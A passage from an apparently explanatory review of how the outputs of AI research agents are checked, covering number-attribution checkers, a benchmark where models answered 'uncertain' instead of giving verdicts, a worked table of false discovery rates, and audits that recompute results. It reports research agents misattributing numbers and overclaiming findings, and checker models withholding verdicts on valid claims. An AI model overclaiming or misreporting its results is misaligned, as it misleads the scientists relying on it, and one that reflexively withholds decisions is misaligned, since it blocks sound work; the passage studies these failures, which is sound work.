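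*Beyond fabrication* applies a stricter test, which checks whether each number in a paper comes from the experiment the paper describes. Searching for the number anywhere in the agent's files is too lenient, since it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. The study's own checker also compares the words around a number with the label of each possible source. It then tests nearby decoy values to see how easily a match could occur by chance.

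When this checker certified a number, it was usually right. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92%). However, it certified only 23% of the numbers it examined, and the annotators could trace most of the uncertified numbers in two samples (57% and 72%). Anyone who treated uncertified numbers as false would reject more sound numbers than bad ones. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the sound numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

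### When the checker answers "uncertain"

A checker can avoid mistakes by declining to decide. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests groups of agents that propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to refute them. It covers biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea is new. In this benchmark, a "positive" is a claim that the checker accepts as valid, which is the opposite of how the term is used above. A false negative is therefore a valid claim that the checker fails to accept, and the false discovery rate is the share of accepted claims that are invalid.

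The benchmark tested whether criticism and attempted refutation would lower the false discovery rate. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the main effect was a sharp rise in false negatives, because the models answered "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict. In many conditions, the false discovery rate could not be calculated because the models accepted no claims, which made the denominator zero.

Suppose that four checkers each assess 100 claims, of which 50 are valid:

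| Checker | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims accepted | False discovery rate | Valid claims not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | 40 | 4 | 9% | 10 |
| Very cautious | 2 | 0 | 0% | 48 |
| Always "uncertain" | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

The very cautious checker has the lowest false discovery rate, but it rejects 48 of the 50 valid claims. A low rate means little unless we also know how many claims the checker accepted.

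GPT-5.4 made the opposite error, accepting nearly every claim, and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. This rate depends heavily on the test set, because a checker that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of invalid claims in the set. Repeated self-refinement, in which a model revises its own work, raised the false discovery rate for every model tested.

A checker is often right to rate a rule inferred from three runs as "uncertain", but that rating is a problem when the evidence is good enough to decide whether the rule holds.

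### Reading the records and recomputing the result

Most of these scores are for detecting faults other than overgeneralisation. EviBound covers missing work, and *Beyond fabrication* covers numbers from the wrong source. Luo and colleagues included post hoc selection but tested mainly for leakage and faulty evaluation. The DiscoveryAgent test includes forms of overclaiming (stronger interpretations, inflated effects and deleted caveats), but its overall F1 combines them with altered numbers and misdescribed methods.

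*VERITAS* (2026), which describes a system for testing hypotheses on imaging data, defines a more direct measure, the "overclaim rate". This is the share of "yes" verdicts that the system's own statistics don't support. It would catch the claim from the three temperature readings, but not a claim that a significant trend between 40 and 60 °C continues to 90 °C, or that the sensor detected carbon monoxide.

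The comparisons above also show the benefit of reading an agent's records, but reading them is different from recomputing the results. In the three-temperature example, an auditor could confirm the number of runs and the slope from the logs, but would have to calculate the interval to discover that the runs don't establish a rise.

Queen and colleagues let some of their audit agents run code, and one of the resulting analyses narrowed an overly broad claim. DiscoveryAgent had studied "relay genes", which both respond to and influence many other genes in immune cells. It reported that the proteins these genes encode are especially likely to be suitable drug targets, but it had used several definitions of a suitable target. The audit agents repeated the analysis with one fixed definition and accounted for some genes being much better studied than others. The link weakened and remained only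 for small-molecule drugs. An auditor that only compared the report with the logs could have passed the original claim, because DiscoveryAgent had never considered how well studied each gene was.

This is one case, and scientists directed the work. None of these studies measured how many more errors an auditor finds by recomputing than by reading. Recomputing is also often impossible. *Beyond the Text* (2026) drew on 188 code repositories produced by research agents, and lists 79 with an unavailable dataset or trained model and 10 with no source code.
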